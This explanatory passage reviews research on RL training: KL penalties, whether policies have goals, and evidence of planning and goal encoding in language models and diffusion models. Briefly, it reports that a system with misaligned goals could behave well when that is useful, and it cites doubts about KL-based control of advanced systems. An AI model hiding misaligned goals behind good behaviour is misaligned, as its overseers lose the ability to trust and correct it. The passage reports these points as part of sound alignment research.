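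Even with a penalty, training may stop before it reaches the target, or the network may be unable to represent that target. The target can also differ, as with GRPO's reversed divergence or an image sampler whose starting noise stays fixed.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain the observation that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilted distribution that is optimal for each $\beta$ has a mean reward $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ higher than the reference model's. This would explain the observation only if training passes close to these optima, which the Bayesian argument doesn't establish.

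A correct update doesn't guarantee good behavior either. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that a KL penalty can't reliably control an advanced system when the reference model is a Bayesian prediction of how a trusted policy would behave.

### Does having a policy mean having goals or plans?

A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so Lambert's thermostat and a lookup table both have one. The formalism doesn't require the trained system to pursue anything, although RL textbooks call it an agent, which suggests that it does. Treating the generator's output as one action or as many doesn't change what the network computes.

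Turner thinks it is appropriate to call a policy an "agent" only after there is evidence about how it works, and compares using the word earlier to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before the investigation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a related doubt about the field's assumption that all goals can be understood as maximizing a reward.

The people who replied to Turner are divided. One prefers to keep the textbook term and remind readers that an RL agent doesn't necessarily plan ahead. Another agrees that "agent" is the wrong word for the policy itself, but finds that treating the whole running system as an agent often predicts its outward behavior well. A third considers the training process a better candidate for an agent than the finished policy, because the process adapts to its environment. Turner leans towards the view that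 RL organizes a model's existing abilities to pursue goals, but doesn't consider this settled.

Behavior alone may not reveal a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with misaligned goals could still behave well when that is useful. Researchers therefore look for plans inside the network. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can detect from information that the model uses.

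In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B has active features for "accountant" before it writes "an". Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, changing the rhyme features changed the final word, but the words before it didn't fit the new rhyme any better.

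Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more planning in couplets across 23 models, starting at 1 billion parameters. They removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and had the model complete what remained. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line already made that rhyme more likely. Their results may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because they tested whether the line helps the rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether changing the plan produces a better line.

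The models Maar and colleagues tested included base versions, trained only to imitate text, so this kind of planning doesn't depend on RL. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but didn't test, that RL could still strengthen it. In imitation training, the next word always comes from the correct text, so failing to plan does little harm, whereas in RL a model must continue from its own mistakes.

There is also evidence for something like goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) defines a goal as a state that forms before the action, can lead to different actions in different settings, and lasts while the action continues. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model a list of programming tasks in its prompt. They could identify the next task about 90% of the time, three tokens before its code began, from 122 attention heads (the parts of the network that retrieve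 information from earlier text). When they copied that signal into the model's processing of a C++ program, the model carried out at least part of the same task about 87% of the time.

However, the model seems to infer the current task again at each step from the prompt and its progress so far, rather than keeping an intention from one step to the next. These goals also come from the prompt, and they are not evidence for the much stronger claim that the model wants reward.

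Research on image models likewise suggests that RL fine-tuning can improve a policy without adding much new computation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) froze the original networks and added vectors to their internal activations, using the same vectors for every prompt and starting noise. This reproduced 90.0 to 96.3% of the reward gains of six RL-tuned image models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the usual RL update.

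Meral and colleagues had fitted these vectors to the outputs of the RL-tuned models. When they instead trained such vectors directly with Flow-GRPO, text accuracy and PickScore improved slightly more than with ordinary RL training. The frozen network must therefore supply the part of the improvement that depends on the prompt, such as which words to draw. This doesn't prove that ordinary RL changes the network in the same way, but blocking one route from the text to the image removed most of the gain from both methods.
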